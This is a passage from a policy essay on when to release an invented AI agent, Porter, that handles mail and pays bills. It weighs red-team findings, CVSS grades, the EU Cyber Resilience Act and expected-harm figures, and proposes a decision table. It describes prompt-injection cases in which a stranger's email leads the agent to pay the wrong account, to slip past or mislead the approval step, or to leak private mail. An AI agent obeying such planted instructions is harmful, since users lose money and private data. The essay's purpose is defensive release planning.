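Developers' release frameworks barely cover approval bypasses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) applies its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, including an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Porter could let strangers empty bank accounts without coming near such a threshold. For Dots, an internal advisory group reviewed a confidential safeguards report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Under this process, how to treat a particular bypass is a matter of judgement.

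Scales for grading software flaws are more specific, but they can mislead here. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether a user has to do something, and how badly the attack affects the secrecy, integrity and availability of data.

Suppose a stranger's email can make Porter pay the wrong account without showing the user an approval request. If the only effect is a high impact on integrity, the flaw scores 7.5, or "high". If the flaw instead shows the user a misleading request, the attack needs the user to tap "approve", so the score drops to 6.5, or "medium". A maker that blocks releases only for "high" flaws would ship the second flaw, even though the user would lose the same amount of money. The lower score assumes that some users won't tap, but a person who sees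 a plausible false screen has no particular reason to refuse.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to a legal rule on this. It covers software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU that connects to a device or network, even if the product is free. It also covers processing on the maker's servers if the product needs that processing to work. If Porter comes with an app, the Act would probably cover both the app and the cloud machine behind it. It is less certain whether the Act covers a service that people reach only through a website.

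Under the annex reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. A bypass that a stranger can trigger by email would surely qualify, but one that works only when the tester has administrator rights might not.

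The Act's definitions do not explain "known". But makers must have procedures for handling vulnerabilities reported by internal and external sources, according to *CHAPTER II*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions. A maker could hardly claim not to know about a bypass that its own red team had reported.

The Act may also weaken the user-responsibility rule. Products must meet its requirements when people use them in ways the maker can reasonably foresee, and the definition of such use takes likely human behaviour into account. Given the studies in the previous section, makers can reasonably foresee that people will approve requests without reading them closely.

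The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its requirement about known exploitable vulnerabilities applies only from 11 December 2027. Makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. A red-team finding alone doesn't trigger that duty, because the definition of active exploitation requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission.

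An exception allows makers to release unfinished, non-compliant software for a limited testing period, much like a preview, if they visibly mark it as non-compliant and offer it only for testing. A "beta" label would hardly justify using this exception for a product that a million people use to pay their bills.

### A million users

In this invented example, Porter has a million users, and each receives 20 messages a day from outsiders. One message in 100,000 is hostile and tries to divert a payment, so 200 of the 20 million daily messages are hostile.

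The red team has found two bypasses. One depends on timing and works in 0.5% of attempts, so it produces about one wrong payment a day. The other works every time and produces 200 a day. If victims take three weeks to notice and the maker needs another week for the repair, the timing-dependent bypass will have produced 28 wrong payments and the reliable one 5,600. Over a year, the timing-dependent bypass would affect roughly one user in 2,700, and the reliable one would affect one in 14.

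| Policy | Rare bypass (0.5%) | Reliable bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Blocked, if the judge manages to reproduce it | Blocked |
| Severity rule | Blocked if grading looks at the harm; may pass if rarity lowers the grade | Blocked |
| Restricted launch, payments off | No wrong payments | No wrong payments |
| Restricted launch, 1,000 users | One in about 1,000 days | One in five days |
| User-responsibility rule | One a day | 200 a day |

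The strict rule works less well for the rare bypass than it appears to. If the judge replays the attack ten times, there is a 95% chance that none succeeds, and the judge may record the finding as "not reproducible". The judge would need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the bypass again. For a timing flaw, it is better to pause the software at the vulnerable moment and make the change by hand. If the flaw exists, it will then appear every time.

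A small preview also provides little evidence about security. At Porter's invented message volume, 1,000 users would receive only about 18 hostile messages in 90 days. If nobody complains, the preview has shown that people can use the product, but almost nothing about how it withstands attack. The low exposure does protect people, though. Even at the 11.2% success rate from Anthropic's preview, those 1,000 users would face only one successful attack in about six weeks.

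Estimating the harm and the benefit in money clarifies the disagreement. Suppose each wrong payment costs £300, and having Porter pay bills is worth 5p a day to each user, or £50,000 a day in total. The reliable bypass costs £60,000 a day, so the maker should switch payments off. The rare one costs £300 a day, so by a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the maker should ship.

That comparison is questionable, partly because attackers who learn of a working bypass will send more messages, so the figure of 200 a day won't stay fixed. The benefit is also spread over a million people at a few pence each, while the loss falls on one person a day who reasonably expected Porter to ask first. A maker that trusts its estimate could promise to refund every victim, which would be cheap on these numbers. If it won't, users have reason to doubt its confidence in the estimate. Even then, a refund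 wouldn't help someone whose mailbox was sent to an attacker.

Good test results should also be judged against the number of attacks expected in use. Zero successes among the 16,600 hostile emails sent to Dots would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate near 0.018% if the trials were independent. At 200 hostile emails a day, that rate would still allow about one success a month. The real bound is higher because OpenAI sent the emails in only 100 runs and one automated system wrote all the attacks.

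### A decision table for Porter

The maker can grade each finding on five factors before anyone discusses the launch date.

| Factor | Points to switching the action off | Points to limits on access or amount | Points to shipping with a dated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Large loss, or private data leaves | Small loss | Nuisance |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo it | The bank or maker usually can | The user can, in a minute |
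| Attacker access | Anyone who can send a message | Someone whose skill the user installs | Someone holding the user's unlocked phone |
| Reproducibility | Expected successes at launch exceed a limit set in advance | Below the limit, with wide uncertainty | Never seen without inside knowledge |
| Containment | None, or it fails with the approval step | Another control limits the damage | Another control stopped every attempt with approval off |

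It is better to start with severity and reversibility than to add up points, because in a total score four mild answers could outweigh one terrible one. If the harm is serious and nobody can undo it, the action stays off unless containment meets the standard in the last column. A low attack success rate isn't enough to allow the action, since attackers can repeat and improve their attempts. For reversible harms, the maker can give more weight to how often the attack works and who can carry it out.

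The next table applies this to Porter. For the entry about paying twice, we assume that the team's tests found this flaw, because Porter's specification doesn't establish whether Porter has it.

| Finding | Decision | Condition for lifting the block or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Skill code can mail the whole mailbox to a new address | No skills at launch | A separate service holds the mail credential, and the test skill fails by every route |
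| The payment screen leaves out the account number | No payments to new or changed accounts | The payment service writes the screen from its own record, and most people in a trial notice a changed account |
| A timing flaw lets the account change after approval | No payments | The service pays only what the user approved, even when a tester forces the change at the worst moment |
| One approval can pay the same bill twice | Payments under a low daily cap, with refunds | The service refuses a used approval |
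| Porter forwards private mail to a known address | No unattended sending | A check on content and recipient stops the leak through every channel, and ordinary replies still work |

The leak to a known address belongs in the table even though it is not a bypass. A policy based only on bypasses would block Porter's release over a duplicate water bill but allow a release with a leak that any correspondent can cause. The maker should first ask what a stranger can make Porter do, and then whether approval was supposed to prevent it.

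The timing flaw should keep all payments out of the release, even though attacks that use it rarely succeed, because the payment service has no other control that would stop the money from reaching the stranger's account. If the bank agreed to hold every payment to a new account for a day and alert the user by text message, the maker could test those safeguards with approval switched off. If they stopped every attack, payments could launch before the flaw was fixed.

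Someone needs the authority to keep an action disabled. In Porter's exercise, that could be the judge, who comes from outside the product team. The maker's chief executive may overrule the judge, but should record the reason and a repair date in writing so that nobody can later call the decision an oversight.

The conditions for lifting a block must be written down before the repair begins. OpenAI's restart of training after the Hugging Face incident is a partial example. OpenAI says that it used a two-week pause to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, and Bloomberg reports that after a later pause the company resumed training once it had cut off the models' internet access. In both cases, the system changed before work resumed. Ending a block because the launch date has arrived does not ensure that anything has changed.

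Once the retests pass on every route to the same harm, the maker can turn payments back on for 10,000 users first. At the hypothetical rates used here, this group would receive two hostile messages a day in total, so a reliable bypass would produce about two wrong payments a day. Complaints may take three weeks to arrive, so the maker should compare every payment with the record the user approved rather than wait for them.

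A decision to lift a block applies only to the version the team tested, so a new harness or model calls for the retests described earlier. If the model changes, the team should also check whether the new one still reports its actions honestly. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's suggested prompts include an instruction to check in before irreversible actions. Porter's maker could reasonably add that instruction, but should not reopen payments because of it.
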